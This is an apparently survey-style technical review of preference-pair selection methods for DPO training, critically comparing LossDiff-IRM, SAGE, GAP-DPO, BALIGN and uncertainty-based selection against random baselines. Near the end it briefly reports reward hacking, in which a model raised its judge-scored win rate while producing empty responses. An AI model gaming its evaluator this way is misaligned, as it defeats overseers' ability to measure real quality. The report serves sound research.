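In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base with LoRA and updated all the weights of three smaller Pythia models. They set aside 20% of UltraFeedback as the validation set and selected training pairs from the rest. A judge model then compared each model's answers after DPO with its answers before, using Qwen3-32B as the judge for the two 8B models and GLM-4-Plus for the Pythia models. The table gives win rates in percent for the two 8B models. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Vicuna-Bench, another set of open-ended questions, has 80.

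| Training pairs | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Vicuna-Bench | Qwen, UltraFeedback | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.6 | 78.4 | 73.8 | 61.4 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 | 68.1 | 61.5 | 64.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4 score filter, 64% | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 | 62.2 | 63.8 | 52.2 |
| Reward-model filter, 64% | 82.7 | 83.8 | 76.9 | 64.2 | 69.4 | 66.3 |
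| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 84.0 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 71.5 | 67.2 |

On the UltraFeedback test prompts, LossDiff-IRM beat the random subset by about 9 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiments with SLiC, a related method whose loss on a pair falls linearly as the margin grows and reaches zero at a margin of 1. Across five models, both training losses and three benchmarks, LossDiff-IRM beat the random subset in all 30 comparisons, by between 5.5 and 18.8 points. The comparisons share data and judges, so they are not independent tests, but a lead this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

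The paper's percentages may make the lead over the full pool look larger than it is. The paper reports an average improvement of 11.42% for Llama across four benchmarks, the fourth being Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. This relative gain is about 8.8 percentage points. For Qwen, the paper reports 15.14%, but its results table gives about 11.2%, or 6.9 points.

The advantage over other filters is less certain. LossDiff-IRM beat the reward-model filter in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but for Llama on UltraFeedback the gap was only 1.3 points. That filter used an OpenAssistant reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, which is weak by current standards, so a better one might close the gap. In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues proposed another filter, which scores each pair by how far the model's implicit margin is from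 an explicit target margin. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it came within about 0.6 points of LossDiff-IRM on average for Qwen.

Gaps of a point or two are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how many training seeds it used. A side experiment that added the validation pairs to the training pool gives a rough idea of the noise. This should change little, since the pairs come from the same dataset, but Llama's win rate fell from 77.6% to 75.2% on UltraFeedback and from 78.4% to 73.2% on AlpacaEval, and Qwen's fell from 62.1% to 52.5% on Vicuna-Bench. If differences of this size can arise without selection, the 1.3-point lead over the reward-model filter means little, but a consistent lead of 6 to 9 points over random selection is still convincing. The experiment also shows that the method's advantage does not come simply from access to more labelled pairs.

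Tuning may also account for some of the advantage, since the random subset had no settings to tune. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount cut from each end of the two scores (0%, 10%, 20% or 30%), measured performance on the evaluation benchmarks, and chose 10% after seeing the results. Win rates rose and then fell as the thresholds became stricter. With four settings and retraining noise of one point, picking the best setting on the test data would overstate that setting's performance by about one point.

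Another weakness is that all the win rates come from language model judges. The preference labels also depend on a language model's ratings, so a style that such models tend to rate highly could raise the win rates without making the answers better for people. The formula for the win rates, which the paper calls length-controlled, counts wins as 1 and ties as 0.5 and doesn't adjust for length. The only controls for length are a 512-token limit on answers and an instruction to the judge to ignore length. This matters because gradient-based scores under DPO depend on response length.

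### What the rule removes

Zhang and colleagues computed exact influence scores at full scale only for Pythia-410M, the smallest of the five models. Training on the pairs chosen by exact TIF gave a win rate of 85.4% on UltraFeedback, compared with 86.1% for LossDiff-IRM, 76.0% for a random subset and 75.3% for all the data. Exact TIF and LossDiff-IRM were also within about a point of each other on the other two benchmarks. These results are direct evidence that gradient scores can improve DPO training, though they come from only one small model.

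The comparison does not show whether discarding the highest-scoring pairs helps, because it includes no model trained on them. The preliminary experiment cannot show this either, because its problems were with the whole top third of pairs by influence, while the final rule discards only the top tenth by each substitute score. The selected set therefore still contains most of the pairs in that top third.

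A test of the discarded pairs has a similar weakness. Llama trained only on the pairs that LossDiff-IRM had dropped reached 64.3% on UltraFeedback, far below its 77.6% with all the data, and Qwen reached 54.8% compared with 61.4%. The dropped set is only 36% of the pool, and training on a random subset of that size would have shown how much of the decline comes from having fewer pairs. The dropped set also mixes pairs from both ends of each score. If only the lowest-scoring pairs were harmful, the result would look much the same, and discarding the highest-scoring ones would be a mistake. Training on each end separately would show whether both are harmful.

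Selecting pairs by loss difference seems to help more than selecting them by margin. Keeping 80% of the pairs by loss difference alone gave Llama a win rate of 82.4% on UltraFeedback, while using the margin alone gave 76.9%, slightly below training on the full pool. The combined rule reached 84.0%, but it also kept fewer pairs, which may partly explain the extra gain. In the one comparison with equal sizes, Qwen trained with SLiC on 64% of the pairs, the combined rule scored 64.4% and the loss difference alone scored 62.4%.

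Zhang and colleagues also reversed a random share of the validation labels before selecting pairs. The table shows the resulting win rates on UltraFeedback.

| Validation labels reversed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 67.3 |
| 10% | 83.8 | 63.8 |
| 20% | 80.8 | 66.7 |
| 30% | 80.7 | 66.0 |
| 40% | 79.0 | 63.9 |

Even with 40% of the labels reversed, both models did better than with the full pool. This is remarkable, because the influence formula suggests that so much noise could turn the validation direction around. If a share $r$ of the labels is wrong, a validation pair with margin $m$ contributes its difference vector to $v$ with an average weight of

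$$(1 - r)(1 - \sigma(m)) - r \, \sigma(m) = 1 - \sigma(m) - r.$$

At $r = 0.4$, this weight is 0.10 for a pair with a margin of 0 and −0.13 for a pair with a margin of 1. Once the first epoch has raised most margins, the noisy validation set could push the auxiliary model in the wrong direction.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the method is robust to this noise because pairs with middling scores are less sensitive to it. The symmetry of the selection rule almost guarantees this, since a band from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains the same pairs if every score changes sign. To first order, the loss-difference filter would therefore select about the same pairs if every validation label were wrong. The margin filter doesn't use the validation labels. LossDiff-IRM therefore resembles an outlier filter more than a method for steering a model towards a target. The validation labels still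 matter somewhat, since Llama lost 5 points as the noise increased.

Win rates on UltraFeedback also changed little when Zhang and colleagues added validation pairs from two other preference datasets. The Pythia models' scores moved by less than 2 points, with no consistent direction. However, more than half of each enlarged validation set still came from UltraFeedback, as did all the training pairs. The method also requires setting aside about 12,200 labelled pairs, far more than a developer is likely to have for a specialised target. These experiments tested selection only for general chat quality. A validation set for a narrow skill such as mathematics would be a much harder test, because the method discards the pairs most closely aligned with that set.

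## Selection rules derived from gradients but computed without them

LossDiff-IRM estimates influence from forward passes. Three methods from 2026 also start from an argument about gradients but simplify it so that no gradient has to be computed. Their final scores come from the model's probabilities, an external rating of the responses, or the words in the pair. Each simplification changes what the score measures, so a method can work for reasons unrelated to its derivation.

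### Squared gradient over curvature

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients*, propose SAGE (Stability-Aware Gradient Efficiency), which re-scores pairs as training proceeds. They start from the Newton step, a gradient step corrected for curvature. For a loss with gradient $g$ and Hessian $H$, such a step lowers the loss by about $\frac{1}{2} g^\top H^{-1} g$. To avoid computing $H^{-1}$, they treat the margin $m$ as the only quantity that training changes. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the loss $-\log p$ has a slope of size $1 - p$ and a curvature of $p(1 - p)$, and the score is

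$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small smoothing constant. The highest scores go to what Wu and colleagues call stable confident errors, pairs that the model firmly ranks the wrong way round.

Unlike an influence score, SAGE uses only the pair's own curvature and no validation gradient, so it gives a pair the same score for every target.

The curvature term also has no effect on the ranking of single margins. Without smoothing, the ratio is

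$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = e^{\ell} - 1,$$

where $\ell$ is the pair's loss. Sorting by this ratio is the same as sorting by loss. Smoothing doesn't alter the order, because the smoothed ratio also falls steadily as $p$ rises. The squared slope alone gives the same order again. Wu and colleagues describe informativeness (slope) and stability (low curvature) as two separate dimensions, but in this formula both depend only on $p$, so two pairs with the same slope always have the same curvature.

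| $p$ | Loss | Slope | Curvature | Ratio | Predicted fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 49.5 |

The last column is half the ratio, which is the loss reduction that the Newton formula predicts. For any $p$ below about 0.28, this reduction exceeds the loss itself, which is impossible because the loss cannot fall below zero. The approximation therefore fails for pairs that the model gets confidently wrong, which are the pairs SAGE ranks highest.

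### What summing and length normalization add

The full SAGE score differs from a loss ranking in two ways. The experiments use noise-contrastive alignment (NCA) instead of DPO. NCA acts on the implicit reward of each response, $r = \beta \log \rho(y)$, as well as on the difference between the two. SAGE computes the ratio for each response separately, adds the two results and divides by the total number of tokens $L$. Without smoothing, this gives

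$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{-r_w} + e^{r_l}}{L} = \frac{2}{L} \, e^{-m/2} \cosh\left(\frac{r_w + r_l}{2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, equals 1 at zero and grows in both directions. The sum therefore raises the score of a pair whose two responses have both become more likely, or both less likely, than under the reference model. Suppose two pairs have equal length and a margin of 0. If both responses have implicit rewards of 0 in the first pair and −2 in the second, the second pair scores 3.8 times as high. This could be useful, since a chosen response that is becoming less likely may need attention, but it has little to do with stability.

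Length matters more at the start, when every implicit reward is 0. Every score is then $2/L$, so pairs are ranked from shortest to longest. SAGE keeps all of its first batch of candidates and gradually tightens the cut to 40%, so the initial ranking does no harm by itself. But a pair with ten times as many tokens as another still needs a numerator ten times as large to get the same score. If $p$ starts at 0.5 on both of its responses, it must fall to about 0.09 on both.

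This suggests another explanation for the main ablation result. When Wu and colleagues removed the curvature term, accuracy fell by 1.0 to 2.9 points on four benchmarks, which they take as evidence that unstable pairs are harmful. But without that term, each response contributes at most 1, only four times its starting value of 0.25. A pair with more than four times as many tokens as an untrained pair can then never score higher than it, however wrong the model is. The drop in accuracy may therefore have come from selecting mostly short pairs. They did not ablate length normalization to separate the two explanations.

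Wu and colleagues also measured curvature in parameter space, along each pair's own gradient. They counted a training step as a spike if its gradient norm was more than twice the running median. The quarter of pairs with the highest curvature had spikes in 21% of their training steps, compared with 5% for the pairs that SAGE kept. This links curvature to unstable training, but it doesn't show that $p(1-p)$ is a good measure of that curvature, which also depends on the gradient of the margin.

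### Rankings that change during training

The training set has 4,134 pairs of mathematics solutions. In each pair, the chosen response has a correct final answer and the rejected response has a wrong one. Wu and colleagues kept 1,659 pairs from the existing Light-R1 dataset after removing duplicates and pairs whose two answers matched. They made the other 2,475 by collecting wrong solutions from a small reasoning model.

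A language model judge sorted the pairs by difficulty, and SAGE divides them into separate pools. Easy pairs make up 90% of the first pool and 40% of the last. SAGE scores each pool with the current model just before training on it, and moves to a new pool every 25 steps.

Wu and colleagues support re-scoring with a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They scored all 4,134 pairs after 50, 150 and 250 steps, and the rank correlation between early and late checkpoints was below 0.5. An epoch on the full set takes about 258 steps at 16 pairs per step, so the ranking changed this much within one epoch.

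Some of that change may be superficial. After 50 steps at a low learning rate, many margins are probably still close to 0, so small movements can reorder nearly tied pairs. The model had also seen only 800 pairs by then, compared with 4,000 by step 250, and training on a pair directly lowers its score. The finding is a good reason not to rely on a margin-based ranking from early in training. It is weaker evidence about gradient similarity, which also depends on the direction of each gradient. Wu and colleagues did not measure how much gradient similarity changes during training.

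### Results on mathematics

Wu and colleagues tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on eight mathematics benchmarks. The table gives results for the 1.5B model, on which they compared the most selection methods. The last column excludes AIME24 and AMC23 because these competition sets have only 30 and 40 problems.

| Training pairs | Average of eight benchmarks | Average without AIME24 and AMC23 |
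|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 35.53 | 42.1 |
| Random subset | 35.43 | 42.5 |
| All pairs | 36.03 | 42.6 |
| Largest gradient norms | 35.69 | 42.9 |
| Highest current NCA loss | 36.34 | 43.2 |
| Gradient similarity, adapted from LESS | 36.58 | 43.5 |
| SAGE | 37.46 | 43.7 |

SAGE leads gradient similarity by 0.89 points on the eight-benchmark average, but 0.73 of those points come from solving one more problem on each of AIME and AMC. One AIME problem changes the average by 0.42 points, and one AMC problem changes it by 0.31. SAGE's average lead on the other six benchmarks is about 0.2 points. The 7B results have the same weakness, since five competition problems account for 1.8 points of SAGE's 2.4-point lead over training on the full data.

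The comparison with random selection is stronger. Wu and colleagues repeated three of the 1.5B runs with five random seeds. SAGE averaged 37.3 (standard deviation 0.6), compared with 36.1 for all pairs and 35.3 for random subsets. Without the two competition sets, SAGE still leads the random subsets by 1.3 points.

The five-seed study did not include gradient similarity. With a standard deviation of 0.6 per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.85, so a lead of 0.89 is no evidence that SAGE is better. Both methods did well here. SAGE needs only forward passes to score the pairs, but total running time was about the same as for training on the full dataset.

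### From gradient alignment to a gap in scores

Jin and colleagues derive a rule for constructing preference pairs, GAP-DPO (Geometry-Aligned Preference DPO), to train a model that writes like a particular user. For each prompt, the model generates ten candidate responses, and an external measure gives each one a score $q(y)$. The method then picks two of them to form a pair. In the experiments, $q$ is ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a response shares with the text the user wrote.

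The target is the expected value of $q$ over the model's responses, which takes the place of the validation loss. A sample of two responses gives the estimate $q_w g_w + q_l g_l$ for its gradient. The dot product of this estimate with the DPO update is the predicted improvement:

$$\beta (1 - \sigma(m)) \left[ q_w \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - q_l \lVert g_l \rVert^2 - (q_w - q_l) \, g_w \cdot g_l \right]$$

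Evaluating this for every possible pair would require a gradient for each candidate. Jin and colleagues avoid that by assuming that the gradients of two responses to the same prompt are orthogonal and equally long. If $C$ is their squared length, the expression becomes

$$C \beta (1 - \sigma(m)) (q_w - q_l).$$

At the start of training, $m$ is 0 for every pair, so only the difference $q_w - q_l$ affects the ranking. The rule, called the utility gap, is then to choose the best and worst of the ten candidates. A second version, the error-gated utility gap, multiplies the difference by $1 - \sigma(\hat z)$, where $\hat z$ is a margin from an earlier or auxiliary model. This favours pairs that that model ranks incorrectly, as SAGE does, but the factor cannot exceed 1.

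### Are the two gradients orthogonal?

Jin and colleagues cite two papers for the assumption, and neither supports it well. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) make similar assumptions in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, mainly "for simplicity". They argue that random vectors in a large model are nearly orthogonal and report a slightly negative average cosine. But two responses to the same prompt from the same model are far from random vectors.

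The other paper gives evidence against the assumption. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show that one DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

$$\Delta \log \pi_w \propto \lVert g_w \rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l \rVert^2.$$

If the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities were orthogonal, each step would make the chosen response more likely and the rejected response less likely. A step can move both log-probabilities in the same direction when the dot product of their gradients is large and positive, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. When they trained Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with DPO on Reddit summaries, both log-probabilities tended to fall together. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*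 (2026) cites eleven papers on the same tendency.

Falling probabilities are only indirect evidence, because a response can also lose probability when the model trains on other pairs. Yuan and colleagues tested the cause more directly on GPT-2 small, using pairs of responses that named the sentiment of a tweet. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the cosine between their gradients became negative. When both responses continued with identical words, the cosine was positive and grew with the length of the shared text. For some identical tokens, the gradients from the two responses had a cosine close to 1. These responses are much more alike than most model outputs, but ten abstracts for the same paper will also share many phrases.

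*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that raising the probability of a chosen response also raised the probability of responses with a similar meaning, which is hard to explain if different responses have orthogonal gradients. Orthogonality is more plausible for pairs with different prompts. In *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, DPO gradients from different pairs within one task had average cosines of 0.04 and 0.006.

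The assumption that the two gradients have equal length is a more serious problem for the derivation. Yuan and colleagues often found a larger gradient for the rejected response, and gradients under DPO tend to grow with response length. Suppose the chosen response scores 0.4 and the rejected one 0.3, with orthogonal gradients whose squared lengths are 1 and 2. The term in square brackets is $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, so the formula predicts that training on this pair will make the model worse, even though the chosen response has the higher score.

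A standard correction removes this problem. Subtracting the other response's score from each score leaves the expected gradient unchanged for random samples from the current model, and it reduces the influence of the overall level of $q$. The estimate becomes $(q_w - q_l)(g_w - g_l)$, and the predicted improvement becomes

$$\beta (1 - \sigma(m)) (q_w - q_l) \lVert g_w - g_l \rVert^2.$$

This quantity is positive whenever the chosen response has the higher score and the gradients differ, whatever their angle or lengths. The basic idea behind GAP-DPO therefore holds without either assumption. The assumptions remove the squared length of the difference vector, so they can change which pair the rule ranks first, but not which of two responses it should prefer.

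### Results on personalized writing

Jin and colleagues tested the rules on Llama-2-7B with LoRA, using data from 50 users with long histories. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure single-word overlap with the user's own text.

| Method | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with a separate adapter for each user (OPPU) | 0.375 | 0.460 | 0.227 | 0.339 |
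| DPO with the user's text against a random model response | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| CoPE, pairs chosen by implicit reward | 0.236 | 0.392 | 0.112 | 0.341 |
| DICE, pairs chosen by implicit reward | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.196 | 0.339 |
| Utility gap | 0.448 | 0.496 | 0.251 | 0.383 |
| Error-gated utility gap | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

The error-gated version beat the best alternative by 7% to 17%. Its lead on book reviews is uncertain because another table in the paper gives OPPU a score of 0.365 on the same dataset, which would reduce the lead from 13% to about 6%.

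These results support choosing pairs by an external score, but they only weakly test the gradient argument. GAP-DPO selects its training pairs by ROUGE, and the evaluation uses ROUGE on other examples, while CoPE and DICE choose pairs without using the user's text. A fairer comparison would give every method the ROUGE scores, or at least include random pairs from the same ten candidates, with the higher-scoring response as chosen. The gate is the only part of the final rule that depends on the model's current margins, and it added less than 0.003 on three of the four tasks.

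The quality of the chosen response may explain most of the gain. Selecting by utility gap always makes the best of ten responses the chosen one, so the model trains towards better text whether or not the rejected response matters. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) concludes that the quality of the chosen response limits what DPO can achieve, and that a wider gap helps mainly because it tends to come with a better chosen response. Keeping the best candidate as the chosen response and varying only the rejected one would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the chosen response's quality.

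Jin and colleagues also generated new candidates and selected new pairs after each epoch, but this had no clear advantage over selecting once. The result is consistent with the drift Wu and colleagues found, because a response's ROUGE score stays the same as the model changes. It suggests that re-scoring is less useful when the score comes from outside the model.

### Avoiding damage to general skills

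Preference training can weaken a model's knowledge, reasoning or coding, a loss known as the alignment tax. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, propose BALIGN, which tries to avoid the pairs responsible. It gives each pair a risk score based on three features:

- **Reference margin** is the average log-probability per token of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, under the model before DPO. Large values in either direction count as risky, and for Llama positive values carry three times the weight of negative ones.
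- **Length difference** is the number of tokens in the chosen response minus the number in the rejected one. Large differences count as risky.
- **TF-IDF similarity** measures how much vocabulary the prompt and chosen response share with a set of general benchmark examples. TF-IDF gives more weight to words that are frequent in one text but rare in the collection. High similarity counts as risky.

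BALIGN rescales each feature's risk to between 0 and 1, adds the results with a weight on the third, and keeps the pairs with the lowest totals. Scoring takes at most one forward pass of the reference model.

The link to gradients is loose. Kim and colleagues argue that a pair the reference model strongly misranks needs large parameter changes. But every pair starts DPO with the same weight, whatever its reference margin. For the second feature, they split the DPO margin into a part driven by length and a part driven by quality. Writing $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the average log-ratio per token of each response, $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, and $\bar n$ for the mean length, the split is

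$$\frac{m}{\beta} = \bar a \, (n_w - n_l) + (a_w - a_l) \, \bar n,$$

where $n_w$ and $n_l$ are the lengths. A large length difference can therefore move the margin without any difference in quality per token. But two long responses of equal length can also have large gradients, and this feature would treat them as safe.

The third feature relies on the strongest assumption, that texts that share little vocabulary have nearly orthogonal gradients. Kim and colleagues did not compute gradients to check this. In the SFT experiments by Kim, Jung and colleagues, answer format affected gradient similarity far more than subject matter did, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

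To test each feature separately, the BALIGN researchers sorted pairs from Anthropic's dialogue dataset by that feature, divided them into fifths and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each fifth. They measured forgetting as the average drop in points on five general benchmarks, and preference gain as the rise in the share of held-out pairs where the model gives the chosen response a higher log-probability than the rejected one.

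| Feature | Forgetting, lowest-risk fifth | Forgetting, highest-risk fifth | Preference gain, lowest-risk fifth | Preference gain, highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| TF-IDF similarity | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The first two features predicted forgetting. TF-IDF similarity was justified by an argument about interference with general skills, but it predicted how much the model learned about preferences, not how much it forgot. A simpler explanation is that pairs resembling benchmark questions on coding or mathematics teach little about helpfulness in ordinary dialogue.

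In the main experiments, each method selected 5% of the pairs, about 2,000. The table gives the average score on the general benchmarks followed by preference accuracy, both in percent.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Qwen, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 / 61.6 | 81.5 / 62.8 | 76.9 / 45.3 | 81.5 / 44.1 |
| All | 71.5 / 65.4 | 79.2 / 66.2 | 71.4 / 53.9 | 80.0 / 52.2 |
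| Random 5% | 74.8 / 64.8 | 80.4 / 64.8 | 75.8 / 52.3 | 80.8 / 47.6 |
| LESS | 72.2 / 64.1 | 79.8 / 63.6 | 74.8 / 49.2 | 79.9 / 48.6 |
| Selective DPO | 71.7 / 67.3 | 79.3 / 66.2 | 71.5 / 55.8 | 78.1 / 53.0 |
| BALIGN | 76.0 / 66.3 | 81.1 / 66.2 | 75.9 / 56.1 | 81.4 / 52.5 |

Much of the protection against forgetting comes from training on fewer pairs, since models trained on randomly selected pairs also forget much less than models trained on the full data. BALIGN scores 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than random selection on general skills. For Llama trained on helpfulness, 1.1 of the 1.2 points come from nine more correct answers on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. The gains in preference accuracy are larger, especially the 4 to 5 points on harmlessness. The researchers tuned BALIGN's weights on held-out data and do not report repeated training runs.

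In the ablation, TF-IDF similarity contributed most to preference accuracy for Llama on helpfulness. Without it, accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.0%, slightly below the accuracy of random selection.

LESS did worse than random selection on general skills in all four settings. This is weak evidence against gradient-based selection for DPO, because the researchers computed the LESS scores from the chosen responses alone, as if for SFT.

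### Should a model train on pairs it gets confidently wrong?

SAGE gives its highest scores to pairs in which the model ranks the rejected response well above the chosen one. LossDiff-IRM instead removes the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins, which are largely pairs of this kind. Both methods discard pairs with very large positive margins. Like LossDiff-IRM, BALIGN avoids pairs that are confidently misranked, but it identifies them by the reference model's own probabilities, whereas SAGE and LossDiff-IRM use the change in probabilities relative to the reference model.

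Label reliability could explain the disagreement. When a model contradicts a label, either of them may be wrong. Suppose a model would order 80% of pairs correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors. If 1% of the labels are wrong, only about 4% of the contradictions come from bad labels, so the model can learn from nearly all of these pairs. If 20% of the labels are wrong, bad labels cause half of the contradictions, and if 40% are wrong, they cause 73%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of human preference data is noisy. A program can check the final answers in SAGE's mathematics pairs, so wrong labels should be much rarer there.

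Two baselines fit this explanation. On the mathematics pairs, selecting those with the highest loss scored 0.9 points above random selection, although that lead is small compared with the variation between runs. On Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, Selective DPO instead kept the pairs with the lowest held-out loss, and it beat random selection on preference accuracy by 1.5 to 5.5 points in all four settings. But the test labels come from the same noisy source, so part of that gain may reflect agreement with the annotators' habits.

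Label quality cannot explain all of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues also discard the pairs whose loss falls most when a model trains on the validation set. Training on good validation data should rarely lower the loss on a mislabeled pair, so these pairs are less likely than most to be mislabeled. The experiments also differ in loss function, how often they score the pairs, and whether they correct for length. Reversing a known share of the Light-R1 labels would isolate the effect of label quality. If label quality explains part of the disagreement, SAGE's lead over random selection should shrink as that share grows, and removing the pairs with the lowest margins should start to help.

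## Comparisons with random selection

Gradient-based scores often beat a random subset of the same size, but many of the leads are only a few points. Three studies add to the comparisons already described. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random selection with uncertainty-based selection. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learn More, Forget Less*, tested LESS and their own gradient method on medical, legal and financial questions. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) includes a method that trains on the examples with the largest gradients in each batch.

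The table gives each lead over random selection in points of the measure that the study used. A dash marks results reported as single figures, with no spread across seeds.

| Study and score | Training objective | Models | Share kept | Lead over random | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, LossDiff-IRM | DPO | five, 410M to 8B | 52–64% | +5.9 to +11.4 (win rate, UltraFeedback) | – |
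| BALIGN experiments, LESS scored as for SFT | DPO | two | 5% | −3.1 to +1.0 (preference accuracy) | – |
| Oh and colleagues, uncertainty | online DPO | four, 1.7B to 7B | same number of pairs | median −1.6 (win rate) | 3 |
| Wu and colleagues, SAGE | NCA | one, 1.5B | 100%, falling to 40% | +2.0 (mathematics) | 5 |
| *LESSER*, output-layer gradients | SFT | four | 0.5–5% | +2.1 (benchmark average) | 3 |
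| *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, top scores | SFT | one, 4B | 10% | −12.6 (mathematics) | 3 |
| Same scores, with quotas | SFT | one, 4B | 10% | +16.4 (mathematics) | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues, LESS | SFT | three, 6B to 8B | 50% | −0.1 to +2.5 (ROUGE-L) | – |
| *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, largest gradients | SFT | two, 7B and 8B | part of each batch | −0.1 to +0.4 (accuracy) | 4 |

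Under DPO, only LossDiff-IRM beats random selection by a large and consistent margin. LESS did worse than random selection in three of the four BALIGN settings. Two other studies of preference pairs provide little further evidence, because Jin and colleagues did not train on random pairs from the same candidates, and the gain that Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found for reward models was too small to distinguish from chance.

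### Uncertainty-based selection in online DPO

In ordinary DPO, the preference pairs exist before training starts. In online DPO, the model writes new responses as it trains, and a judge labels pairs of them. Oh and colleagues tested whether it helps to choose which pairs the judge labels. They used 10,000 examples for each of three goals. The harmlessness and helpfulness examples came from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and the general instruction-following examples came from UltraFeedback. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. Both selection methods used the same number of labels and ran for 625 training steps.

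The selection rule, active preference learning (APL), has two stages. It first picks the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, estimating the entropy from $M$ sampled responses:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)$$

From those prompts it then picks the pairs whose two responses differ most in implicit reward.

APL had no consistent advantage over random selection. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of goal, model and judge. It was ahead in all six combinations with a GPT-5 judge, by 3.4 to 18.7 points, and behind in all three with Beaver, a reward model for safety. APL also took 181 seconds for each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model, compared with 9 seconds for random selection.

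The details of APL's selection rule may explain part of this. The entropy estimate adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so as written it favours prompts that get long answers. The second stage can pick pairs that contribute little to training. If two responses differ by 4 in implicit reward and the judge agrees with the model's ranking, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is 0.02. The weight is 0.98 if the judge disagrees, but APL chooses the pair before the judge labels it.

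The main exception is Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. Oh and colleagues also measured each model's accuracy on seven general benchmarks before and after training. With random selection, Gemma's accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points under the Beaver judge and 12.4 under DeBERTa, a weak reward model. With APL, it changed by less than half a point. The standard deviations for random selection were 14 to 16 points, about what would result if one run in three lost nearly 30 points and the others lost little. APL may therefore have prevented an occasional large loss of accuracy.

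This protection did not extend to UltraFeedback, where average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three combinations with random selection and three with APL. Gemma-2B with the Skywork judge was among the three for both methods. Over all 27 combinations, random selection had six such falls and APL had three. If each fall reflects a single failed run, random selection had 6 failed runs out of 81 and APL had 3, which is too few to establish a difference.

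Win rate alone would not have revealed some of these failures. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the number of empty responses in a sample of 16 rose from 0 to 16 by step 500, while the win rate rose from 0.50 to above 0.70. The same judge labelled the training pairs and determined the win rates in this study, so a model can raise its win rate by exploiting that judge's mistakes.

These results are evidence that random selection is a strong baseline, at least when all the responses come from the current model. They don't count against gradient-based selection, because APL uses neither gradients nor a validation set. A good selection score could help more with a fixed pool that mixes several sources and annotators, because such a pool has more bad pairs to remove.

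### When the top scores come from one source

*Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, an SFT study that originally aimed to save computation, shows how much the result can depend on how a developer uses the scores. The researchers stored the pool's gradients at step 80 of a LESS warm-up run and recomputed only the validation gradient at step 120. The resulting ranking correlated at 0.95 to 0.99 with the fully recomputed one, but its top tenth missed 10% to 22% of the examples that full recomputation selects.

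They then recomputed gradients for the 30% of examples with the highest old scores. For the rest, they converted the old scores to the new scale using a linear fit to the recomputed examples. An example outside the top 30% would need an unusually large change to reach the top 10%. In all seven settings, the method selected the same 1,000 examples as full recomputation. On Qwen3-4B, this reduced one round of scoring from 67 minutes to 20. The first round still needs every gradient, so the overall speed-up is about 1.5-fold over two rounds and 2.3-fold over five.

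This stability contrasts with the rapid drift Wu and colleagues found in margin-based scores, although the intervals and training objectives differ. It also depends on waiting until training has settled. For Qwen3-4B at step 120, the top 1,000 examples selected with gradients from step 40 had only 57% to 60% overlap with the recomputed set.

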